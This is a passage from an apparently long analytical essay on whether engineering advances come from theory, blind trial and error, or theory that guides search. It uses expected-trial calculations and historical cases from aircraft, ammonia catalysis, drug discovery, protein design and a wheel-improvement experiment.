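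A dozen trials is very few, though. If 2% of changes to an architecture led to much better results, a dozen independent attempts would have only about a 22% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, about 22% of the changes would have to work. Either the researcher was lucky, or changes like these work surprisingly often, or the researcher had a good idea of which ones to try.

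## The case that understanding works by directing search

A researcher who tries a dozen changes to a network, with a good idea of which ones to try, is using both understanding and search. People who take the middle position think most engineering works this way. Search finds what works, and understanding reduces the number of failures along the way. To defend this view, they only have to show that knowledge makes the next trial more likely to succeed, even if no one can explain the finished product.

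### What knowledge is worth

Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The engineer always makes one trial, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start. So the expected number of trials, N, satisfies

N = 1 + (1 − p)N,

which gives N = 1/p. If some piece of knowledge raises the probability to p′, the expected number falls to 1/p′. When a trial costs c, the knowledge is worth buying if it costs less than

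(1/p − 1/p′) × c.

If p = 1/1,000 and p′ = 1/300, the knowledge saves 700 trials on average. If a trial is a short simulation that costs $1, the knowledge is worth $700, and almost all research costs more than that. If a trial costs $10,000, the same knowledge is worth $7 million, and a company could pay several specialists for years to get it. The knowledge can be shallow, since an engineer who knows only which 70% of the candidates can't work gets exactly this improvement.

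People can also reuse knowledge. Research that costs $100,000 would be a waste for one search with $1 trials, but it would pay for itself over 143 such searches. Reuse favours knowledge that also applies to the next product, such as a theory of loads for bridges, over facts about a single trained network.

The number of trials saved depends heavily on how rare success was. Tripling the odds from one in a million saves about 667,000 trials on average, while tripling them from one in 30 saves 20. Someone who works where trials are cheap and many changes help may therefore reasonably conclude that theory is a waste of time, while someone who builds rocket engines, where trials are expensive and few changes help, may reasonably conclude that it is worthwhile.

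Knowledge loses value as trials get cheaper if the problem stays the same, but engineers with cheap trials often take on harder problems. If the cost of a trial falls by a factor of 100 and engineers respond by looking for designs that are 1,000 times rarer, tripling the odds that a trial succeeds becomes worth ten times as much.

All this assumes that the knowledge is correct. If the good candidates are all among the 70% that a theory excludes, an engineer who trusts the theory completely will never succeed. LeCun accused the researchers who abandoned neural networks of roughly this mistake. A more careful engineer could follow the theory for 300 trials and then go back to the full range. This lowers the expected total from 1,000 trials to about 560 if the theory is right, and raises it to 1,300 if the theory is wrong. On average, it saves trials if the theory has more than about a 40% chance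 of being right. Following the theory for 900 trials saves trials only if that chance is above about 57%. Engineers can therefore benefit from a theory that is probably wrong, if they abandon it soon enough.

### Sixty random draws

There is a well-known calculation that makes random search look very good. Each of sixty independent draws misses the best 5% of settings with probability 0.95, so the chance that at least one of them hits it is

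1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954.

This holds regardless of how many settings there are or how they interact, and it requires no understanding. Knowledge can't add much here, because with p = 1/20, someone who knew the answer in advance would save only 19 trials on average.

But a design can be in the best 5% and still not work if nearly all the candidates are bad. Suppose only one design in a million works. The best 5% of a million designs then includes 49,999 that don't work. Sixty random draws have about a 0.006% chance of finding the one that does, and a 95% chance would take about three million draws.

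So the calculation is reassuring only when someone has already chosen a range that contains many decent candidates. People who tune the settings of a machine learning program have usually chosen such a range, because they know roughly what worked on similar programs. The same is true of automated search over neural network architectures, where random sampling is a reasonably good baseline.

### Parts that affect one another

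Good designs are much harder to find when the parts interact. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each with ten possible versions. If the best version of each part doesn't depend on the others, an engineer can test the versions of one part at a time, with everything else fixed, and keep the best. That takes about 10 × 10 = 100 tests. If the value of every version depends on all the other choices, the engineer may have to test all 10^10 combinations to be sure of finding the best machine. At one test per second, 100 tests take less than two minutes, while 10^10 take more than 300 years.

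Most machines are somewhere in between. If the ten parts interact only in five separate pairs, the engineer can test the 100 combinations of each pair, for 500 tests in all. But to do this, the engineer must know which parts form the pairs. Knowing that two parts don't affect each other can therefore save more work than knowing a great deal about either one.

This means Flint's factorization helps with search as well as trust. When a part has a simple and accurate story, people can replace it without retesting everything else. A team that tests one change at a time, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM3, also assumes that useful changes help on their own. If two changes helped only in combination, each would fail its test and the team would drop both.

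However, 10^10 is the worst case, and search often does much better. The billions of weights in a neural network interact heavily, yet gradient descent finds good values without anyone specifying which weights belong together. It can do this because a small change to a weight has a small effect that the computer can calculate. Interaction is a much bigger obstacle when choosing between architectures or materials, because there is usually no gradient to follow.

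### Blind improvement of linked parts

The cost of making a product often falls by a steady percentage each time the manufacturer's total output of it doubles. A typical figure is 20%, so the 200th aircraft costs 80% as much as the 100th. This is a power law, in which cost is proportional to total output raised to a negative power, −α.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a paper that appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2011, showed that blind trial and error can produce such a curve. Their imaginary product has n components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects the costs of d components, counting itself. Each attempt at improvement goes as follows:

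1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than the old total, and otherwise discard them.

Nothing in this procedure uses knowledge of the product or of earlier attempts, apart from the costs reached so far.

The simplest case is a single component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its expected cost after t attempts is

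c(t) = 1/(1 + t),

or 0.1 after nine attempts and 0.01 after 99. When the cost is c, a new draw beats it with probability c, and a successful draw cuts it in half on average. So every success brings about the same percentage improvement, but the wait for each is about twice as long as for the one before.

With linked components, the cost eventually falls in proportion to

t^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The exponent depends on the number of links but not on the number of components. Links slow things down because d new costs drawn at random must add up to less than the old total, and this gets rapidly less likely as d grows. Cutting the cost in half takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts in total. If γ is 1, that means twice as many attempts when components are independent, eight times as many when each change affects three components,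 and about a thousand times as many when it affects ten. When γd is 3, the cost falls to about 79% with each doubling of attempts, which is close to the typical figure for real products.

In real products, some components have more links than others. A component can get cheaper when engineers redesign it or another component that affects it, and the easiest of these redesigns determines how fast it improves. The components that improve most slowly become bottlenecks and hold back the whole product. In one of the simulated designs, a single bottleneck came to account for most of the cost. The total cost stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply when a rare redesign succeeded. A design with four equally bad bottlenecks improved much more steadily.

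This gives the search position some support, because a process without any understanding produces a curve of the right shape. But the support is weak. Earlier models had also produced power laws, other kinds of curve plausibly fit some of the real data, and McNerney and colleagues had not yet compared their predicted rates with the history of actual products. They suggested doing so with the charts engineers already draw of which parts affect which, such as one for a car's braking system. But γ is hard to measure separately. Attempts at improvement are also hard to count, so researchers would have to use a substitute such as total output.

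Understanding could also affect γ, which depends partly on how good inventors are at finding improvements. If engineers who understand their materials find cheaper versions more easily, γ is lower and costs fall faster, but the curve is still a power law. So the shape of the curve isn't evidence of how much the engineers knew.

The links between components are fixed in the model, but a real engineer can change them. If an engineer redesigned a product so that each change affected two components instead of three, halving its cost would take four times as many attempts rather than eight times as many (with γ at 1). McNerney and colleagues recommend reducing the links for this reason, and they accept that an "intelligent designer should be able to do better" than random attempts. This fits well with the middle position that trial and error can produce the improvements while people who know how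 the parts are connected speed it up.

### What patents say about science

Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, looked for evidence in real inventions that understanding directs search. They treated invention as a search through combinations of components, and proposed that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, steers them away from hopeless ones, and encourages them to continue after failures. They expected science to help most when the components interact strongly.

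MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, an article for managers based on this work, gives an example of each. IBM, Xerox and others had spent millions of dollars on inkjet printing without producing a reliable product, because the ink, the heating elements and the electrical pulse all affected one another. Hewlett-Packard succeeded, and the article credits its team's grasp of the physics of superheated liquids. But by the article's account, a technician named John Vaught made the initial breakthrough before his colleagues turned to the physics journals. So the physics seems to have helped turn a promising effect into a product rather than suggested the effect.

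Lord Corporation, which makes dampers, is a clearer example. In the 1980s it was working on fluids that thicken in an electric field. Dave Carlson, an engineer there, calculated that such fluids would be impractical even at their best. Because of this, the company switched to fluids that respond to a magnetic field. It tried a variety of them and found that a particular oil with iron filings and additives worked best. It then studied how the iron particles break down.

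The article's example of persistence is David Wong of Eli Lilly, who kept working on a group of compounds related to the allergy drug Benadryl although they had shown no promise. He had a theory about how brain cells absorb serotonin, and the work led to the antidepressant Prozac. But a theory that keeps people going through failure is only useful if it's right, and the article's cases are all successes chosen afterwards, with no example of a company that persisted for years with a wrong theory.

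MIT Sloan Management Review says that "shotgun sampling", making a huge number of random trials, works when variations are cheap and the test is accurate, and it doesn't claim that science is always the better choice. For the light bulb, Thomas Edison's laboratory tried about 1,000 combinations of filament, vacuum, voltage and bulb shape, and judged each by how long the bulb stayed lit.

Without such a good test, trials that are easy to run can still leave a lot of work. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works and the test wrongly passes 5% of the rest. About 50 useless candidates then pass for each good one, and someone has to tell them apart by a slower method. If knowledge raises the share of good candidates to one in 300, that number falls to about 15. Knowledge can also improve the test, which might help more than choosing better candidates.

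The statistical evidence comes from American patents. According to Marx and Fuegi (2019), in *Reliance on Science in Patenting*, Fleming and Sorenson took patents from May and June 1990 and counted the patents' references to other kinds of documents as a sign that the inventors had relied on science. They used the patent classes an invention combined to estimate how strongly its components interact. They report that the results support their thesis and that science is most useful when components interact strongly.

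According to an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, inventions made with a scientific "map" are on average twice as important as inventions that recombine independent components. This comparison mixes the effect of science with the effect of working on interacting components, which the article describes as more likely to produce breakthroughs. A fairer comparison would be between inventors who use science and inventors who don't, working on equally difficult combinations.

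The count of references is also a rough measure. When Marx and Fuegi picked ten such references at random, only six were to scientific articles. The others included product brochures or manuals and a document from the patent office. Patent lawyers and examiners told Marx and Fuegi that inventors supply most of the scientific references, so these probably reflect what inventors had read. But applicants list earlier work because the law requires it, and an inventor may know an article without having used it.

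Later research mostly points the same way. Leiden Madtrics' *Tracing science-technology-linkages through patent in-text references* reports that patents citing more scientific articles receive more citations from later patents, even among patents of the same year and technology class. *Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions* (2021) cites studies in which patents were more valuable if they were closer to science or cited better papers. One exception comes from biotechnology, where one might expect science to matter most. Marx and Fuegi describe a 2003 study of 116 biotech firms in which Gittelman and Kogut found that reliance on important scientific papers was associated with fewer high-impact inventions.

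These are correlations, which could arise because well-funded laboratories both read more science and make better inventions. A more basic problem is that patents record only inventions that somebody considered worth patenting. They don't record how many failures came before, so they can't be used to test the central claim that science reduces the number of trials. When a calculation like Carlson's stops a company from wasting five years, there may be no patent.

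A machine learning lab could test Shah's claim by splitting its budget between changes backed by an argument and random changes. The lab would see its failures as well as its successes, so the two success rates would estimate p′ and p.

### How much one experiment tells

The formula for the value of knowledge treats each trial as a success or a failure that teaches nothing. Real trials teach something, but a bare success or failure doesn't teach much. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a trial succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

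−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is one bit when p is 1/2, about 0.14 bits when 2% of trials succeed, and about 0.01 bits when one in 1,000 does. An engineer who expects failure and gets it has learned almost nothing.

This makes Olah's argument for looking inside models more precise. He called even his estimate of one or two bits per experiment optimistic, and the formula supports him when most changes fail. Picking one change from 1,000 equally promising ones takes about ten bits, so if inspecting the model gives far more information than an experiment does, a researcher wouldn't need much of the right information to go straight to a good change.

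Information directs a search only if it changes the next choice for the better. A file of a network's weights contains billions of bits, but reading them all would not tell a researcher what to try next. Olah's curvature example would change the choice, but nobody has shown that the new choice is a good one. Ordinary experiments can also be more informative than he suggested. Without looking at any neurons, a researcher can see how the error fell during training, which tasks improved and which examples the model still gets wrong. Inspecting a network also takes time that could go to running more experiments, so the fair comparison is how much useful information each method yields per dollar.

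Researchers seem to want this kind of direction. Olah asked a number of people he respected at leading machine learning groups what would make them care about interpretability. Nearly all wanted it to give them practical steps for improving their models.

A commenter on evhub's post imagined theorists explaining the best current models, and experimenters using those explanations to narrow down what they try. The experimenters would then produce better models, still with plenty of trial and error, and nobody would quite understand the new ones. Understanding would speed up progress but always be one model behind. So the middle position could be entirely right about progress and still not answer Flint's worry about trust.

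### Where the three positions disagree

All three positions can accommodate an engineer who thinks a bit and tests a bit. They differ in what they predict about four questions.

1. What did past engineering rely on? If understanding comes first, the people who developed aircraft, chemicals and drugs should have known why their designs would work before they tested them. If search comes first, the explanations should mostly have come later and made little difference. If understanding directs search, there should be many trials but fewer than blind search would need, with the largest savings where trials were expensive and parts interacted.

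2. What has machine learning relied on, and do cheap automated trials change this? Sutton would expect general methods and more computation to account for most of the gains, while Brooks would expect to find human knowledge in the structure of the networks. Automation lowers the cost of a trial, which makes knowledge less valuable for a fixed problem but may also lead people to attempt searches that are hopeless without it.

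3. Can people understand systems that search has found? Flint and Sutton both give reasons for doubt. To prove them wrong, Olah would need to find parts whose descriptions stay accurate when the network meets new inputs.

4. Does that understanding improve the next system? A researcher could understand a network very well and learn only facts that don't carry over, or that a dozen quick experiments would have revealed for less money. Olah's deliberate design requires that changes chosen by looking inside a model beat changes chosen without looking, after counting the cost of the inspection.

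## What aircraft, catalysts, drugs and proteins show

To judge what past engineering relied on, we need to know what people understood when they started, how many variants they tried and what later theory added. Most histories leave out at least one of these, but rough numbers exist for a few famous projects.

### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

Wilbur and Orville Wright started from other people's data. The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had published tables of how strongly a curved wing lifts at different angles, and engineers used such tables in the formula

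L = k × S × V² × C

where L is the lift, S the area of the wing, V the speed of the air, C the number from the table and k a constant for the pressure of moving air. The brothers' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted from Lilienthal's data, according to NASA's *Wright Wind Tunnel Models*.

The Wright brothers first checked the tables with a wheel mounted on a bicycle. They attached a curved plate to the wheel, positioned so that the wheel would stay still if the tables were right. According to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, the brothers pedalled hard and the wheel turned. This showed that something was wrong, but the device was too crude to show what.

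They then built a wind tunnel, with balances made from hacksaw blades and wire. According to NASA, in October 1901 they cut between 100 and 200 small wings out of sheet steel, tested them quickly, and chose about 30 for detailed measurement. NPS History puts the total at more than 200 surfaces in about two months, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission puts the number of wings in the formal tests at 38.

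The models in the Wright brothers' detailed wind tunnel tests differed in one feature at a time, so comparing two of them showed what that feature did to lift and drag. NASA's Tom Benson writes that the brothers used the data for their 1902 glider and for the propellers of their 1903 aeroplane. According to Centennial of Flight, they had never tested the 1902 glider's wing in the tunnel. They had learned enough from the other wings to choose it, whereas a plain search would have led them to build the tested wing with the best score.

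They also discovered that Lilienthal's tables were mostly right and that the error was in k, a constant credited to the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. The usual value was 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour), but the Wrights' measurements implied about 0.0033. Correcting k explains only part of the missing lift, because it lowers the predicted lift to two thirds of its old value, and the glider had produced only one third. The brothers' wings also differed from Lilienthal's in outline and curve, so his numbers didn't strictly apply to them.

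LeCun listed the aeroplane among the inventions that came before their theory. He is right about the mature theory. In 1918 Ludwig Prandtl published a way to calculate the drag that a wing creates by producing lift. In the best case its coefficient is

C² / (πA)

where A is the wing's span divided by its width, so doubling A halves this part of the drag. The Wrights had already found by measurement that long, narrow wings do better, and had roughly doubled A between their 1901 and 1902 gliders. Prandtl's theory allowed engineers to work out the effect for wings that nobody had tested. But the Wrights were hardly ignorant in 1901. They had a formula with one bad number in it, and they needed the formula to know that something was wrong.

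### Parameter variation

Engineers call the Wrights' method parameter variation. They choose a few features that describe a device, change them systematically over a useful range and measure performance each time. They chart the results so that a designer can estimate how a new version will perform, even if nobody can derive its performance from theory.

The best-known example is William Durand and Everett Lesley's tests of model propellers at Stanford between 1916 and 1926. They varied the features that define a blade's shape, the speed of the airstream and the speed of rotation (Painter 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*). Their first series had 48 models. Propeller theories existed by then, but they weren't accurate enough for choosing a propeller.

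However, Durand and Lesley could use a more general piece of physics. For propellers of the same shape, and ignoring some smaller effects, the thrust is

T = ρ n² D⁴ × f(V/nD)

where ρ is the density of the air, n the number of turns per second, D the diameter and V the airspeed. Physicists couldn't calculate the function f for a given blade, but they knew that it depended only on the single ratio V/nD. Without that knowledge, an engineer who wanted ten airspeeds, ten rotation speeds and ten diameters would need 1,000 tests for every shape. With it, ten tests at different values of the ratio are enough, and the results from a small model also apply to a full-sized propeller.

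So theory cut the number of tests by a factor of a hundred, but it didn't predict the result of any of them. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who turned to history, devoted a chapter of *What engineers know and how they know it* (1990) to the propeller tests. In a later talk, *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001), he described how research engineers also use experiments to find out how far they can trust a theory in design.

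Parameter variation is hard to classify as either understanding or search. Durand and Lesley learned more than which propellers were best. They learned how a propeller's performance changes with its shape, but not why it changes that way. Shah and Flint could fairly count this knowledge as a story that a designer can rely on, and LeCun could just as fairly point out that it came from trying things.

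### The ammonia catalyst

The search for an ammonia catalyst looks much more like plain trial and error. Ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertiliser, forms when nitrogen combines with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction runs in both directions and settles at a balance. It gives off heat and turns four molecules into two, so chemists knew from thermodynamics that low temperature and high pressure would favour ammonia. At balance, the pressures of the three gases satisfy

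p(NH₃)² = K × p(N₂) × p(H₂)³

where K depends on the temperature. If the mixture is one part nitrogen to three parts hydrogen at a total pressure P, and only a little of it has turned into ammonia, the share of ammonia is about 0.32 × √K × P. At 200 atmospheres, it is therefore up to 200 times as large as at ordinary pressure.

A catalyst speeds up the reaction but can't change its equilibrium constant, K. At the temperatures that the known catalysts needed, even a perfect one would have produced almost no ammonia at ordinary pressure. Someone who ignored the thermodynamics could have tested catalysts in an open tube for years without making a useful amount.

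Fritz Haber worked out suitable conditions for making ammonia, and in 1909 he showed chemists from the German company BASF a small high-pressure apparatus that made it with an osmium catalyst. Osmium is extremely rare, so BASF gave Alwin Mittasch, who had joined the company as an assistant to the engineer Carl Bosch, the job of finding another catalyst. He looked for one based on iron oxide, according to *Basic research at the highest level* (2025) from the Max-Planck-Institut für Kohlenforschung.

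Mittasch's team built small pressure tubes that each took a few grams of material, which made trials fairly cheap. By early 1912 they had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 substances. But the discovery needed less blind luck than those numbers suggest. A Swedish iron ore had worked far better than purer iron, and Mittasch suspected that its impurities were helping, so he deliberately added other substances to iron. By 1910 the team had a good catalyst of iron with small amounts of alumina and potassium oxide. Many of the tests came later and found no clearly better catalyst.

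The team also couldn't have tried everything. Choosing three ingredients from a list of 50 gives 19,600 combinations, even before varying the proportions. The ore gave Mittasch a clue about which combinations to try. The clue came from a trial, but it was about causes, and he used it the way Flint used his puzzling "403 Forbidden" error.

Gerhard Ertl worked out the mechanism much later, in the 1970s and 1980s. He showed that the slow step is the splitting of nitrogen molecules on the iron surface, and that potassium makes this easier. He received a Nobel Prize in 2007 for his work on surfaces. Factories meanwhile went on using BASF's iron catalyst, with a few more additives. Researchers are still working out what the additives do. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports that they form cement-like material inside the catalyst, and that their distribution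 affects how active and stable the catalyst is.

The history of ammonia synthesis supports the search position on one point. Chemists made ammonia on a huge scale for decades without knowing how their catalyst worked, and they kept using it after they found out. But the same history counts against the idea that search could have succeeded without theory, since thermodynamics determined the pressure at which every test took place.

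Chemists can now narrow such a search before it starts. New Atlas describes a team at the University of New South Wales that wanted a catalyst for a greener way of making ammonia. The team used earlier research to pick 13 metals with useful properties, such as absorbing nitrogen well. Each metal can be in or out of the mixture, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations. The team gave a machine learning system information about the metals, and it cut the list to 23 combinations.

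That is a large reduction, but 23 random draws would also have had a 69% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations.

### Counting drugs

Drug discovery provides larger samples. In target-based discovery, researchers choose a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that they believe matters for a disease, and then look for a compound that acts on it. In phenotypic screening, they test compounds on cells or animals to see whether the disease or some sign of it improves (UNC, *Two main pathways*). Researchers who use a target still often test enormous numbers of compounds, so the two approaches differ mainly in how they score a candidate. A compound's effect on the target is a good score only if the theory linking the target to the disease is right.

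Early drug researchers had little choice but to search by trial and error. Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues made 900 compounds and tested them on rabbits infected with syphilis, according to *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans*. Compound 606 became the drug Salvarsan, which came into general use in 1910. Ehrlich was varying an arsenic compound that already worked against other parasites, so the search wasn't random. Later, in the golden age of antibiotics, researchers simply checked whether bacteria grew. They often worked out how an antibiotic acted only years after its approval, according to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*.

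In 2011, David Swinney and Jason Anthony counted how researchers had discovered the drugs that the US regulator, the FDA, approved between 1999 and 2008. In 2014, Jörg Eder and two colleagues, all employees of the drug company Novartis, published a similar count and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Both teams looked at first-in-class drugs, which work in a way that no earlier drug did.

| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
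|---|---|---|
| Approvals covered | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Target-based small molecules | 17 | 45 |
| Drugs found without a target | 28 by phenotypic screening | 33, of which 8 by phenotypic screening |
| Biologics (mostly antibodies and other proteins) | 25, in a separate group | 33, all target-based |

Part of the disagreement is about biologics. Eder's team counted them as target-based, which gave 78 target-based drugs out of 113. Without biologics, the target-based lead shrinks to 45 against 33.

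The teams also defined phenotypic screening differently. Eder's team used the term only for testing a large number of compounds with no target in mind, and found eight drugs that came from this. It put another 25 in a separate group because they had started from compounds with known effects on the body. The chemists who developed those 25 didn't know the target either, but the known effects gave them a good idea of which compounds to try.

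The longer period also matters because new drugs took a median of 20 years or more from first idea to approval. All but four of the drugs that Eder's team classed as found without a target originated before about 1985, when the tools for target-based work arrived. A count that stopped in 2008 may therefore have been too early to judge the target-based approach.

Even so, the different periods probably don't explain the whole difference. Swinney and Anthony's 50 small molecules included five outside their two main groups. If researchers found those five without a target as well, the total without a target is 33, the same number Eder's team found over a period five years longer. In that case, either every new first-in-class small molecule from 2009 to 2013 began with a target or, as seems more likely, the two teams classified some of the same drugs differently.

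Arash Sadri's recount, *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (2023), traced the origins of all approved small-molecule drugs and concluded that a much lower share, only 9.4%, came from target-based tests. But his sample includes many drugs that predate such tests, so the figure is better evidence about the history of medicine than about which approach a company should choose now.

Target-based discovery has probably become more common since then. Okuyama (2023), in *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022*, found that antibodies and medicines made from nucleic acids each made up a growing share of these drugs. To design a nucleic acid medicine, researchers generally need to know the genetic sequence it should act on.

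None of these counts gives a success rate, because they leave out the projects that failed. Suppose that 80% of projects between 1999 and 2008 had been target-based and 20% phenotypic. With 17 successes against 28, a phenotypic project would have been more than six times as likely to produce a first-in-class small molecule. With equal numbers of projects, it would have been only 1.6 times as likely. (The shares are invented, but Swinney and Anthony did say that the industry's main focus was on targets.)

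Their figures for follower drugs, which resemble earlier drugs, are more helpful. Of 164 such drugs, 83 came from target-based work and 30 from phenotypic screening. We would expect this if understanding directs search. Once a first drug has shown that a target matters, other companies can aim at it with some confidence. Before that, the target is a guess, and sometimes the guess is wrong even though the drug succeeds. *A Decade in a Systematic Review* mentions several drugs that turned out not to work through their supposed target, and reports that around 7–18% of FDA-approved drugs have no defined target.

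### Proteins by evolution and by design

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Subtilisin E, an enzyme that breaks down other proteins, is 275 amino acids long, so there are 20²⁷⁵ possible chains of that length. Nobody could test them all, and for a long time chemists couldn't calculate which ones would work.

Frances Arnold first tried to improve enzymes by reasoning about their structure, with little success. She then switched to directed evolution, in which she made random changes to an enzyme's gene, had bacteria produce the variants, tested them, kept the best and repeated the process. In 1993 she and Keqin Chen reported a version of subtilisin E that was 256 times as active as the natural enzyme in a solvent that sharply reduces its activity. She shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this method.

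The method works because each round starts from the last success. Subtilisin E has 275 × 19 = 5,225 variants that differ in one amino acid, but more than 13 million that differ in two. An experimenter can find one helpful change, keep it and then look for another, without knowing why either helps. This takes thousands of tests at most, provided that each change helps on its own. But the search began with an enzyme that natural evolution had already made nearly right for the task.

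Computational designers instead try to specify a new protein before making it, often one that binds to a chosen target. In work from 2022, David Baker's group tested between 15,000 and 100,000 designs for each target, and for most targets well under 1% of them worked. In 2025, Martin Pacesa and colleagues published BindCraft, a program with success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target. When the success rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, the expected number of designs that must be tested in the laboratory to find one that works falls from 1,000 to 10.

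Antibodies are harder to design. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 system bound their targets. It tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one that bound for half of them. If every design had a 16% chance of binding regardless of the target, at least one of 20 designs would bind for about 97% of targets. So the 16% is an average over targets that the system handles well and targets where it mostly fails. These are the company's own results, and binding to a target is only an early step towards a useful drug.

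Protein designers still screen candidates, but they now do much of the screening on computers and test tens of candidates in the laboratory instead of tens of thousands. BindCraft starts from a poor sequence and improves it by following gradients through AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, then discards candidates that fail further checks.

What biologists call design here is largely directed search in the sense used for Flint's garden shed, because nobody assembles the protein from parts with simple stories. The knowledge that directs the search is in AlphaFold's weights, which gradient descent found using protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining. People needed understanding to collect those structures and build the network, but the designer may be unable to explain why one sequence folds better than another.

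### The wheel experiment

These examples are all historical, and nobody can rerun them with less theory. In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues tried something closer to a controlled test. They gave students a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible.

Placing the weights close to the hub makes the wheel faster because it is easier to spin, and an uneven arrangement can make it faster by giving it a better start. With 12 positions on each spoke, there are 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels.

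The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed their last two wheels and their speeds to the next person. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

The average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person's last wheel to 145.7 for the fifth person's. The maximum was about 154, so the chains made around 70% of the possible improvement. The students' average score on the test of how well they understood the wheels stayed about the same, at 4.60 out of ten for the first person and 4.47 for the fifth.

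In another 14 chains, each student also wrote down a theory for the next. This made no clear difference to the wheels' speed. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both effects. Students who inherited a theory about keeping weights near the hub mostly built balanced wheels, and this narrower search kept them from noticing the effect of uneven weights. They did better on questions about keeping weights near the hub and worse on questions about uneven weights.

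The experiment doesn't show what a correct theory would have done, because so few students had one.

Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did rise along with speed. They had noticed that the original test offered a "no difference" answer that was never correct, so they left it out of their new test. Someone guessing would choose that answer about a third of the time, as *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains.

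The extra option is a flaw, but it isn't obvious that it could hide learning. Suppose a student knows k of the ten answers and guesses the rest. With three options the expected score is

k + (10 − k)/3,

so each further answer the student learns adds two thirds of a point. With two options it would add only half a point. The useless option therefore lowers everyone's score but makes real learning slightly easier to see. It could still have hidden something if students with weak but correct hunches chose "no difference" to be safe.

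Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the wheel experiment a third time with 90 people. Scores on the test of paired wheels rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. But participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. The researchers concluded that the original test was the wrong one, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

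This weakens the claim that nobody learned anything, but it doesn't establish that learning made the wheels faster. Someone who inherits two fast wheels can write a decent theory by looking at where the weights are, so the improvement could have produced the understanding. To test this, experimenters could give some chains a correct theory at the start, some a wrong one and some none.

Other critics pointed out that the students weren't searching blindly. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Morin observes that learners "do not tinker at random", since the students avoided arrangements that were bad in every way. Derex and his colleagues had said much the same in their paper, and thought the students' intuitions had probably sped up their progress.

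Derex later limited his own claim. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (2022) separates improving something that relies on known effects from bringing in a new effect. Bicycle makers got more speed by enlarging the front wheel until the machines became dangerously unstable. The chain drive removed that limit. Derex thinks that improvement within fixed limits needs little understanding. In his example, violin makers changed the sound holes from circles to f shapes over several centuries, which doubled how efficiently the air inside produced sound. The pace is consistent with small copying errors and buyers or makers keeping the better instruments. But he expects causal reasoning to matter when people bring in an effect that gives no benefit until they have combined it with others. He admits that experimenters, including himself, have almost entirely studied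 the easier kind of improvement.

The wheel has only 20,736 arrangements and no parts can be added, so it is clearly of the easier kind. Understanding may also matter more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people can keep copying a technique successfully while everything stays the same, but often need to know why it worked to adapt it to new materials or a new task. Conditions did not change in this way during the wheel experiment.

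### Which cases become famous

Most commonly in these cases, people knew enough to choose where to look or what to measure, tested dozens or thousands of variants, and learned the full mechanism later, if at all. Mittasch had thermodynamics, Ehrlich had an arsenic compound that worked on other parasites, and Durand and Lesley had a law for scaling up their models. This pattern fits the middle position best. The Wrights were closer to Shah's picture, because they used their tests to choose a wing they hadn't tested. Arnold's work on enzymes and the students' work on wheels were closer to blind search, though both started from something that already worked.

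It is harder to say how much testing the knowledge saved. Nobody ran Mittasch's search without thermodynamics or Ehrlich's on random chemicals, so there are no figures to compare with theirs. The propeller tests are an exception, because the scaling law implies a definite saving.

The choice of cases also distorts the record, because histories leave out failures just as research papers do. Suppose ten companies each test 2,500 substances, and only one finds a good catalyst. A historian who writes about the winner will report 2,500 trials, although the industry ran 25,000.

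Inventions with a dramatic story are also more likely to become famous. According to Painter, engineers used parameter variation widely, but historians hardly studied it until Vincenti wrote about the propellers. The method produces charts that many designers use, but it has no single moment of discovery. An argument based on well-known inventions will therefore tend to miss the kind of work in which theory and testing are hardest to separate.

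Even a famous test result can depend on a lucky choice of aircraft. In 1928 American government engineers found that a new engine cover, cowling No. 10, cut drag dramatically, and it won a major prize the next year. NASA's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* points out that the cowling wouldn't have performed nearly so well on a Stinson aircraft as on the two planes that made it famous. Few people outside aeronautical engineering understood this.

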